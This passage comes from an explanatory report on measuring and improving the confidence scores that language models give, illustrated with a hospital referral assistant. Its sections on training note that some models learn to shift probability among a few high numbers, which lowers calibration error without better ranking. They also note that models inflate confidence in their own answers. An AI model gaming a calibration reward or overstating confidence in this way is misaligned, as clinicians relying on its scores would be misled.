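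Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did much better. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models, and their average calibration error on LifeEval was 3.7%, compared with 15.0%. They also rounded less. Multiples of five made up 61% of their numbers and 91% of the other models' numbers. The reasoning models in the study were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, and the others included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025 and have since been superseded.

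The hard–easy effect could mislead a hospital that tests the assistant mainly on clear-cut letters. The stated confidence will look too low in those tests, and someone will reasonably suggest lowering the cut-off. But the assistant will be overconfident on the difficult letters, which the gate is meant to catch.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error was 2.5% on LifeEval, the best of the 11 models, and 19.8% on ConfidenceBench, where it was among the worst. The two studies also used different prompts and handled bad replies differently, but the most likely reason for so large a gap is that their questions differed. A model's published calibration score is therefore a very weak guide to how well calibrated it will be on referral letters.

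### Whose answer it is, and how the question is worded

A model may rate an answer more highly when the answer appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six open-weight models using multiple-choice questions. They placed each of the four options in turn, with identical wording, either in the model's own previous reply or in the user's message, then asked how likely that option was to be correct. The models gave percentages that were 18 points higher on average when the option was in their own reply, and with verbal grades the gap was 27 points. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%, but for options in the model's own reply the totals averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the models were asked.

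GPT-5.2, a commercial model that has also been superseded, showed the same bias, with gaps of 11 points for percentages and 22 for verbal grades. This is easy to remedy with a second call that presents the mark as part of the material and doesn't mention where it came from, such as "This referral carries the mark 'routine'. How likely is that mark to be correct?"

The benefit may be smaller in practice than these figures suggest. Three of every four answers in the main test were wrong by design, so anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration there. An assistant that is right nine times in ten has less to gain. The bias persisted in tests without listed options, but its size varied a lot. On school arithmetic, the gap for the larger Qwen3 model was under one percentage point. The study also doesn't report whether the new framing is any better at ranking right answers above wrong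 ones. If it only lowers every confidence score, an engineer could do the same afterwards without a second call.

A more basic worry is that the number may not depend on the answer at all. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. They reworded the instructions in ten ways and sampled ten answers to each question. Stated confidence was very steady when only the wording changed, as it should be, but it was almost as steady when the meaning of the answer changed. On their sensitivity measure, where the ideal score is 1, stated confidence scored 0.03 on science questions and 0.07 on questions about obscure facts.

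If the assistant marks a letter "routine" with 85% confidence on one run and "urgent" with 85% on the next, one of the marks must be wrong, and the confidence scores don't show which. The model may have rated how easy the letter looks instead of how likely the mark is to be right. Ordinary tests can miss this. In a simulation from the same paper, a score based only on each question's difficulty, not the answer, had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score can help a gate pick out difficult letters, but it can't help a verifier choose between two marks. The hospital can test for the problem by taking letters whose correct marks are known, swapping in a wrong one and checking whether the confidence falls.

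The steadiness under rewording also has limits. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence. Scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, enough to flip between 4% and 9% of accept-or-reject decisions at a threshold of 0.8. The study used only 100 trivia questions, so the percentages are rough. Still, a hospital that rewords its prompt should rerun its tests, because the new wording can change which answers the system accepts.

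### Two separate signals inside the model

A model's stated confidence might be poor because the model has no usable information about its own errors, or because it has that information but the information doesn't reach the output. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, based on experiments on three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

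In one experiment, researchers asked a model to answer questions, 50 times each, without mentioning confidence. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict how often the model got each question right. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy. A second probe, fitted to activations from a prompt that asked only for confidence, predicted the number the model would state.

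Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). Adding a multiple of a confidence direction to the activations raised or lowered the model's stated confidence. On maths questions, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence went from 23% to 99% across the range of strengths tested. A pipeline that read the accuracy signal and adjusted the stated confidence to match it reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

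The intervention is stronger evidence than the angle. Almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and perpendicular probes can still give correlated readings when the activations are correlated. Stated numbers can also carry information about correctness despite this finding, as those of Opus 4.6 clearly did on ConfidenceBench.

Other results are mixed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.55 for stated confidence on Gemma 3 4B, barely above chance, and up to 0.84 for a probe. But *Not One Belief* (2026) tested a prediction, made in advance, that a probe would beat stated confidence after a user had argued for a wrong answer. The probe's advantage was only 0.06, with a margin of error that included zero. Stated confidence was also predicted to rise after such arguments, but it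 fell by 0.17. The assumption that a probe can always recover hidden knowledge is therefore too simple, at least once users start arguing.

Miao and Ungar recommend asking for confidence separately, because when a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the internal directions for confidence and accuracy went from mildly aligned to strongly opposed. This supports using a second call, but with GPT-3.5 in 2023, the second call was worse on all three datasets. The experiments aren't equivalent, because Miao and Ungar's separate prompt didn't show the model an answer to rate. Nobody seems to have established which approach works better for current models. A hospital can find out for its own assistant in an afternoon by running both prompts on the several hundred letters it has already marked.

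### Rewarding an honest number

Prompting a model for its confidence is limited by what the model learned in training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards reasoning models only for correct answers. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found that this left small Qwen3 models very overconfident, as measured by the probability they gave to their final decision. Ordinary training on labelled examples calibrated them much better.

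Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence. The reward is

y − (c − y)².

The first term pays for being right, and the second subtracts the squared error of the confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the model receives 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and −c² otherwise. The expected reward is therefore

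p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

In the last form, the term (c − p)² is never negative and is zero only when c equals p, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. For a mark that is 80% likely to be right, the expected reward is 0.64 for stating 0.8, 0.60 for stating 1 and 0.55 for stating 0.5.

The peak expected reward is p², which rises with p. A model can't gain by choosing an answer it is sure is wrong and honestly reporting zero confidence, because that earns nothing. The logarithmic penalty common in forecasting lacks this property. With that penalty, a fifty-fifty answer with an honest confidence of 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberate error with zero confidence, so training would sometimes favour the deliberate error. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded penalties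 such as the squared one avoid this problem if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create real uncertainty. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the new reward cut calibration error from 37% to 3% and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other datasets, the calibration error was 21%, meaning that confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 points. This was a large improvement over 46% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 40% for the untrained model.

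### Numbers the model never tries

Training with a reward can only reinforce outputs the model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled stated confidence from three open models before any such training and found that fewer than 5% of the values were below 0.5. The values were similarly concentrated at the high end when the answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

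Their analysis explains why the prior is hard to escape. In a simplified model of the training, the push towards a number equals the probability that the model currently states it, multiplied by how much better that number scores than the model's current average. Suppose the model gets a question right 40% of the time. Stating 0.40 would score about 0.30 better than stating 0.95, but if the model states 0.40 once in a thousand tries and 0.95 otherwise, the push towards 0.40 is only about 0.0003. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had learned to shift probability among a few high numbers. Between an easier and a harder set of maths problems, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

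The remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers to that question and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.6, so right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, but the different targets train the model to separate right answers from wrong ones. The examples cover all target values equally, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. Wrong answers train only the confidence number, so the model doesn't learn to copy their reasoning.

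Starting from CalibSFT improved average results across 16 benchmarks for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. With the reward above, calibration error on maths fell from 14.5% to 8.6% and AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions, far from the maths training data, the error fell from 31.2% to 18.2%, but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Of the confidence scales compared after CalibSFT, steps of 0.01 gave the lowest calibration error on maths, but a scale of 0 to 9 did better on general questions, with an error of 16.7% against 18.2%. A choice of "low", "medium" or "high" gave the weakest ranking on both. Dai and Wang also found an advantage for a coarser scale in models without this training, so finer steps aren't a safe default.

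Cacioli had already run into the same obstacle in an independent, preregistered experiment that trained Gemma 3 4B to state how often it would answer a question correctly. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the plan kept only questions where its most common answer was right. This removed 893 questions, including almost all of those with low targets. After training, the model nearly always stated high confidence, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points. Under the preregistered rules, the project had to stop.

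Cacioli then put the 893 questions back and reached an AUROC of 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. This fix was not part of the preregistered plan and needs replication. The resulting confidence scores were also closer to a yes-or-no flag than a probability, because the model stated 5% or 95% almost every time, and its "95%" answers were right 77% of the time. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training, which is a large loss for a referral assistant. Still, a model won't learn to state low confidence if it is trained only on its successes, and a hospital's archive of tidy, uncontested referrals would give it only successes to learn from.

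### What training teaches

A model that is well calibrated after training may have learned to detect its errors, or it may have learned something easier that usually accompanies correct answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. They trained ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics always differed from the training topics. The predictions came from a probe trained together with the model, not from a number in the text, so they bear only indirectly on stated confidence.

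Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, which most studies would report as a success. Yax and colleagues also compared the predictions with answer consistency, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right.

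For arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, one Qwen3.5 model's predictions correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. For medicine, where the test topics were further from the training topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on medical or scientific ones. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the prediction resembled consistency. Predictions also began to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

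The two quantities usually agree, because a competent model is mostly consistent on questions it gets right. They differ when a model reliably picks the same wrong answer, and in those cases the trained confidence was far too high. Yax and colleagues suspect that such errors may be undetectable from within the model, since a false belief learned from the training text can be as firm as a true one. The experiments leave out long reasoning and large models, either of which might change this account. The out-of-domain results for CalibSFT do fit it well, since calibration improved there much more than ranking did.

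The letter about a rare inherited condition is a worrying case. The symptom is mild, so the assistant would mark the letter "routine" on every run. A model trained on thousands of ordinary referrals could give that mark a confidence of 0.95 because its answer never varies. Adding marked letters about the condition to the training data should help with that condition and closely related ones, but probably not with other rare diseases.

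## Measuring confidence without asking the model

A hospital can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, the variation between its answers on repeated runs, or its internal activations, or have a second model judge the answer. Some of these methods need access that commercial providers may not give, and each one misses certain errors.

### Token probabilities

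A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and software can record the probability of the token the model picked. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36, their product. Longer answers get lower products simply because they are longer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual correction, which is to take the Tth root of the product for an answer of T tokens. In this example, the cube root of 0.36 is 0.71. This method needs no extra model calls, because the model has already computed the probabilities.

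The probability a model assigns to an answer measures how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that mean a patient's thyroid is overactive, but split it about evenly between "hyperthyroidism" and "an overactive thyroid", so that neither phrase scores much above 0.5. A common misconception stated in familiar words can score far higher.

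Fixed options avoid the wording problem. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, gave each option a one-token code, told two open-weight models to reply with only the code, and read the probabilities of the codes before the models wrote anything. In the referral assistant, A could stand for "urgent" and B for "routine". If A gets 0.66 and B gets 0.33, dividing each by their total of 0.99 gives confidences of 0.67 and 0.33. How well calibrated these confidences are depends heavily on the model. Across 22 multiple-choice datasets, the expected calibration error was 6.3% for Qwen3.8-27B and 20.8% for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, which had an average confidence of 94% but was right 73% of the time.

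The order of the output also affects the probability of the decision token. If the assistant writes its reasons first and they end with "so the patient can safely wait", the token "routine" is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the case was at the start. This may partly explain why Yaldiz and colleagues found such high probabilities on the final decisions of reasoning models.

A related method uses a second prompt to have the model classify a finished answer as true or false. The prompt contains the letter and the proposed mark, and software reads the probabilities the model gives to the words "true" and "false". If "true" gets 0.72 and "false" gets 0.18, the confidence is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18), or 0.80. This takes one short extra call and also works for free text, because the wording of the answer no longer matters. But an error in the model that produced a wrong answer will usually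 raise the probability of "true" as well. Models may also be biased towards one of the two words. On eight yes-or-no datasets, Deußer and colleagues found that Qwen gave "yes" an average probability of 0.41, although "yes" was the correct answer 52% of the time.

### Who can see the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its token probabilities, but customers of a commercial model see only what the provider returns, which can differ between models from the same company. A hospital should therefore send a test request to the exact model version it plans to use before designing a gate around these probabilities.

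Some providers now sell option probabilities as a separate product. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched its Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, as a beta in October 2026. In mid-November, Weisser and Lukassen looked for such products on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models (*Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, 2026). They list models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google but none from Anthropic, and OpenRouter rejected every request to Google's.

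### Agreement and semantic entropy

Methods based on repeated answers need only the model's text output. The assistant reads the same letter ten times with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the confidence in a mark is the share of runs that gave it. The ten calls can run at the same time, so they increase the cost but add little delay. The commercial models that Weisser and Lukassen tested don't accept a setting for the amount of randomness, so a hospital using one of them can't control how much the answers vary.

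Ten samples are too few for a precise estimate. Roitman calculates that estimating a proportion to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take 97 samples, and getting within 5 points can take 385. With ten samples, the margin can be as wide as 31 points. Suppose the assistant would mark a certain letter "routine" on 80% of runs, which is below the gate's cut-off of 0.84. The letter will still pass by chance about 38% of the time, because passing takes only nine matching answers out of ten.

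Counting matches is easy with two marks but not with free text, where the same answer can appear in ten different wordings. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning first. Lin and colleagues credit the idea to work by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues in 2024. A small language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The score is then the entropy of the groups,

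H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. The unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

Suppose a doctor's letter describes weight loss and the assistant has to name the likeliest cause. Of ten sampled answers, six say in various words that the thyroid is overactive, three say diabetes and one says depression. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

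If software had treated all ten wordings as different answers, the entropy would have been ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. If all ten answers had meant "overactive thyroid", they would have formed one group with a share of 1, and the entropy would have been −1 × ln 1 = 0.

Zero entropy shows only that the answers agree. Ten wrong answers with the same meaning score the same as ten right ones, so the patient in the last case might still have cancer. The letter about the rare inherited condition has this problem. Entropy also isn't a probability, so the gate can't compare 0.90 nats with 0.84 until an engineer uses checked cases to convert one scale to the other. There is little reason to calculate entropy for the urgent-or-routine mark, because a 7–3 split always gives 0.61 nats and the 70% share is easier to use.

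### Adding a probe

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (March 2026), Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues tried to catch these consistent errors with a probe. They tested four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral) on three sets of 1,000 questions: general trivia from TriviaQA, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and medical exam questions from MedicalQA. For each question, a model gave one answer for marking and ten more for calculating semantic entropy.

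The probe is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Trained on 700 questions with marked answers, it uses the language model's activations just before it starts to answer to predict whether the answer will be right. A second logistic regression combines the probe's output with an entropy-based score. Phillips and colleagues tried three such scores: token probability, semantic entropy, and the output of a probe that needs less computation and predicts whether semantic entropy will be high.

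Qwen's results on TriviaQA are the clearest evidence for the method. Many of its answers had zero semantic entropy even though some were wrong, and the probe gave many of the wrong ones a higher risk. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910. The average results across all four models are less impressive.

| Score | TriviaQA, alone → with probe | BioASQ, alone → with probe | MedicalQA, alone → with probe |
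|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65 → 0.81 | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.62 → 0.66 |
| Predicted entropy | 0.74 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.61 → 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 |

Phillips and colleagues' detailed results for full semantic entropy don't support their description of the improvement in AUROC as consistent. The probe raised AUROC in only five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, three of them with Qwen. For Ministral on MedicalQA, it lowered AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628.

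They also tested whether a gate would achieve its target error rate. They set the threshold on one group of questions, using targets between 5% and 30%, then measured the error rate among accepted answers in another group. With semantic entropy on TriviaQA, the average gap between the target and actual error rates fell from 8.4 to 5.3 percentage points when they added the probe. On BioASQ, the gap rose from 10.9 to 15.6 points, mostly because of Qwen. Each test group had only about 150 questions, so some of these differences may be chance.

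The claim in the paper's title still holds, because no entropy threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones when both have an entropy of zero. The remedy, which combines token probability with a probe, looks most useful as a lower-compute substitute for semantic entropy. It scored 0.81 on TriviaQA without any repeated answers, close to the 0.83 that semantic entropy scored with ten, but it was further behind on the two medical datasets.

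A probe needs the model's weights and marked cases similar to those it will be used on. Yax and colleagues' results suggest that on unfamiliar subjects it may mostly detect consistency. Because this probe reads the activations before the model answers, it rates the letter and would give the answers "urgent" and "routine" the same score.

### Separate verifiers

The verifier can score how well the letter and the guideline support the proposed mark. It doesn't need access to the first model's internals, but it requires at least one extra call. If it is a similar model with similar training, it may share the first model's mistakes. It can also approve a mark that rests on a withdrawn guideline.

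Even when models only have to check a claim against a supplied document, they often make mistakes. Deußer and colleagues tested models on 29,320 examples from 11 sources, using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims so that guessing scores 50%. Jev, the commercial model their study focused on, averaged 78.6%, Qwen 76.9% and Gemma 75.6%. Jev's results ranged from 59.8% on one source to 90.6% on another. A hospital should therefore treat such a model's approval of a claim as one more uncertain score.

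### Scoring each claim

When a long answer has a single confidence score, the clinician can't tell which sentence to doubt. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (August 2026), Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda score each claim in five stages.

1. The model writes its main answer and, optionally, several more samples.
2. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, splits the main answer into claims of at most 15 words that make sense on their own, replacing "she" with "the patient", for example.
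3. A verifier checks each claim. It can be another language model, a system that retrieves documents, or a web search.
4. Software turns the result into a number from 0 to 1. With commercial models it converts a verbal grade, and with open-weight ones it uses the claim's average token probability.
5. A correction fitted on claims whose truth is known adjusts the numbers. The system can then average them, or take the lowest, to score the whole answer.

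The fourth stage can also use agreement between samples. The confidence is then αf + (1 − α)v, where f is the share of samples that contain the claim, v is the verifier's score and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If eight of ten samples mention the patient's weight loss, the verifier gives the claim 0.6 and α is 0.7, the confidence is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74. In the fifth stage, the choice between the average and the lowest score also matters. Four claims scored 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30 average 0.79, which could hide a false reason for a "routine" mark, while the lowest score would reveal it.

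These are the calibration errors, compared with a corrected token-probability score for the whole answer. TruthfulQA is the set built around common misconceptions.

| Model | TriviaQA, whole answer | TriviaQA, by claim | TruthfulQA, whole answer | TruthfulQA, by claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 0.6% | 11.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.4% | 12.6% | 6.6% | 41.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 12.3% | 5.7% | 37.6% |
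| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 20.0% | 15.4% | 50.6% |

The 0.6% is the paper's most striking result, but it is weaker than it looks. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.623 and the Brier score worsened from 0.165 to 0.208, so the claim scores matched average accuracy better but ranked answers worse. The best α for that test was 1, which means the whole score came from agreement among samples and none of it from the verifier. The paper's estimate of about six calls per question (one to answer, one to split and about four to verify) leaves out the repeated samples.

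On TruthfulQA, the claim scores did worse for all four models. GPT-4o repeated misconceptions fluently, and the scores reflected its confidence. For such questions, Abbasli and colleagues recommend active cross-examination, in which one model questions another over several rounds. This reduced GPT-4o's error to 11.2%, but Mistral's was 99.7%, so it isn't dependable. All of these models are now old.

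Splitting an answer into claims still helps show a clinician what to check, even if the confidence scores need more work. With a reasoning model, the splitter should process only the final answer, because the many intermediate steps would dominate the average. Someone should also check the splitter's output, since a manual inspection of 50 examples found errors in up to about 12% of claims.

### Models that only score options

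TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026. The user sends a document and a question with a fixed list of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer, never text. Weisser and Lukassen call such products typed decision models and count about 17 vendors within two months. Roitman describes the general design as a network that reads the document and answers in a single pass, scores every answer and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's full design.

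Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 datasets for under $10. Its calibration error on multiple-choice questions was 2.8%, less than half of Qwen's. On a task that involved sorting bank customers' requests into 77 types, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% when they kept only the most confident half of its answers. But calibration was worst where accuracy was low. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, Jev was right 79% of the time and its calibration error was 12.9%.

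*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) tested Jev on items whose true probabilities were known and found it better calibrated on yes-or-no questions than on multiple choice, where it tended to return a very high probability once an option was at least 50% likely. Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal this because most of their questions have one definite answer, unlike a question about a referral whose symptoms turn out to be serious in 60% of patients. The hospital could therefore try asking "Is this letter urgent?" as a yes-or-no question and compare the results.

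Weisser and Lukassen made the most direct comparison with stated confidence. For each of 317 test cases, they asked 16 option-scoring models and seven general models for the probability that a message expressed an intention to leave a given company. Crowd workers, not real customers, wrote the messages for a game-like chatbot. F1 combines the share of messages expressing this intention that a model found with the share of messages it flagged that did express it, and a perfect score is 1. "Automatic share" is the largest share of cases, taken from most to least confident, that a model could decide with at least 95% accuracy.

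| Model | Source of probability | F1 | Calibration error | Automatic share | Median time | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Stated | 0.94 | 3% | 100% | 1.50 s | $0.684 |
| d1.2-ultra (Liquid AI) | Option score | 0.94 | 3% | 100% | 0.30 s | $0.009 |
| Jev 1.14 | Option score | 0.94 | 7% | 99% | 0.26 s | $0.019 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Stated | 0.90 | 6% | 78% | 1.51 s | $0.033 |
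| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Option score | 0.87 | 6% | 59% | 0.39 s | $0.032 |
| Solar Decide (Upstage) | Option score | 0.83 | 8% | 25% | 1.30 s | $0.027 |

The best option scorers matched the best general model at a small fraction of its price, but the option-scoring format didn't guarantee better confidence estimates. GPT-6 Luna did slightly better when it stated a probability than when OpenAI's decision product returned one. The general models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the test doesn't show how option scorers compare with general models at higher settings. Weisser and Lukassen chose and measured the automatic share on the same cases, so it will probably be lower on new ones.

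For some messages, the right answer depended on a rule that the label didn't state. A customer who switches from Swisscom to Salt is leaving one company and joining the other, so the right answer depends on which company is asking. On such cases, Mammoth-1, an option scorer built from a general Qwen model, was right 77% of the time, while the Qwen model itself was right 96% of the time. The label "urgent" has a similar problem, because the hospital's guideline defines what it means.

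An option scorer can replace a general model's stated confidence when the possible answers fit in a short fixed list, one reading of the evidence is enough to decide, and the scorer has done at least as well on the hospital's own marked letters. The question should state the hospital's rule in full. The list of options should stay the same after testing, because Roitman cites work by Rajput and colleagues in which adding an irrelevant option shifted the scores of the others by 3–12%. If a general model still writes the mark and its reasons, the gate should use the option scorer's probability for that mark, even when the scorer gives the other mark a higher probability.

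For the referral assistant, option scores are a sensible first choice for the mark, with a verifier for the written reasons. Other systems may need a different combination.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work and delay | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of option codes | Token probabilities | At most one short call | Fixed options |
| Average token probability | Token probabilities | None | Short text with little variation in wording |
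| Probability of "true" | Token probabilities | One short call | A single answer or claim |
| Agreement | Text only | About ten calls, which can run together | Fixed options or numbers |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus a small model to compare meanings | About ten calls, then the comparisons | Short free text |
| Probe | Model weights and several hundred marked cases | Almost none once trained | Questions like those in its training data |
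| Verifier | Text and the supporting evidence | One call or more, after the answer | Answers that documents can confirm or contradict |
| Claim-level scoring | Text only | About five extra calls, plus any repeated samples | Long answers with several claims |
| Option-scoring model | A vendor's service or open weights | One call, often under half a second | Fixed options that one reading can settle |

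## Testing whether the confidence scores are right

A hospital can judge confidence scores only by running the assistant on letters for which the hospital already knows the right marks. The statistics are fairly simple, and misleading results more often come from the choice of letters and the quality of the labels.

### Letters and labels

The letters should be a random sample of those that arrive, including bad scans and letters that mix up two patients. People tend to remove such letters before a demonstration, and a test without them will make the assistant look better than it is.

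A random sample contains few rare cases. If one letter in twenty is urgent, 1,000 letters will include only about 50 urgent ones, and perhaps none about the rare inherited condition. The hospital can add more of these letters, as long as it reduces their weight when it calculates overall figures. If letters about rare conditions make up 1% of arrivals but 10% of the test set, each of those letters should count as 0.1 of a letter and every other letter as 1.1.

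The set also needs letters that nobody could mark, such as one with its second page missing. Any mark on these letters is an error, so the useful measure is how many the gate accepts. That number belongs on a separate line, because it depends on how many such letters the tester chose to include.

Two senior clinicians should label each letter independently, without seeing the assistant's mark. They should work from the current guideline and the right patient's blood results, even where the assistant retrieved the wrong ones, or the test will miss retrieval errors. A language model would be a cheaper labeller, but the test would then measure agreement with that model. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports this problem in a test of Laya, a small open-weight option scorer, on synthetic office cases labelled by another model. The labelling model had missed at least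 one duplicate invoice, so a scorer that spotted the duplicate could be counted as wrong.

Clinicians make labelling errors too, and a larger test set doesn't cure the resulting bias. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show how it arises. Let m be the true share of right marks at some confidence, a the chance that a labeller counts a wrong mark as right, and b the chance that they count a right mark as right. The measured share is then

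a + (b − a)m.

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, marks that are actually right 95% of the time will appear right 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 86% of the time, so a calibrated score of 0.95 would look nine points too high. An engineer who knows a and b can reverse the formula to recover the true rate. Hanada and Futami also estimate a and b from overlapping labels, but their method assumes that labellers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for two clinicians who learned the same guideline from the same consultant.

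Using only the labels that both clinicians agree on removes most independent errors. If each clinician is wrong 10% of the time, they agree on 82% of letters, and only about 1% of the agreed labels are wrong. This excludes the other 18%, which are probably the harder letters.

A majority vote is the usual way to settle those, but *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues that it is the wrong standard when the disagreement is genuine. Suppose ten clinicians read the weight-loss letter and six mark it urgent. Scored against the majority, a confidence of 1 in "urgent" gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a confidence of 0.6 gets 0.16. Scored against a clinician picked at random, a confidence of 1 averages 0.4, while a confidence of 0.6 averages 0.24, the best possible. Using the majority vote therefore rewards overconfidence on the letters where doubt is justified. *Confidence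 Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) scores confidence against the full spread of labels instead. Having ten clinicians read every letter would cost too much, but a hospital could convene a small panel for the letters on which the first two disagree, and report the results for those letters separately.

Finally, the hospital should divide the letters into a fitting set and a final test set, with all letters about one patient in the same set. Engineers can use the fitting set to adjust prompts, probes and thresholds as often as they like. They should use the final test set only once, after settling everything else. Careless reuse of data can make calibration worse. Nandakishore found that refitting a correction on cases that the model had already trained on raised its calibration error on new cases from 0.024 to 0.087.

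### A thousand referrals

Suppose the assistant marks 1,000 letters and its confidence takes only five values. The results, again invented, might be these.

| Confidence | Letters | Right | Share right | 95% interval | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 360 | 90% | 87–93% | 0.05 | 0.0200 |
| 0.85 | 250 | 190 | 76% | 71–81% | 0.09 | 0.0225 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 96 | 64% | 56–72% | 0.11 | 0.0165 |
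| 0.65 | 120 | 66 | 55% | 46–64% | 0.10 | 0.0120 |
| 0.55 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 39–61% | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| All | 1,000 | 752 | 75.2% | 73–78% | 0.075 | 0.0750 |

A reliability diagram plots this table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. All five points here lie below it, so the assistant is overconfident throughout. A good diagram also shows the number of letters and the interval at each point. A calibrated assistant could easily have produced the result for the 80 letters at 0.55, but almost certainly not the result for the 250 at 0.85.

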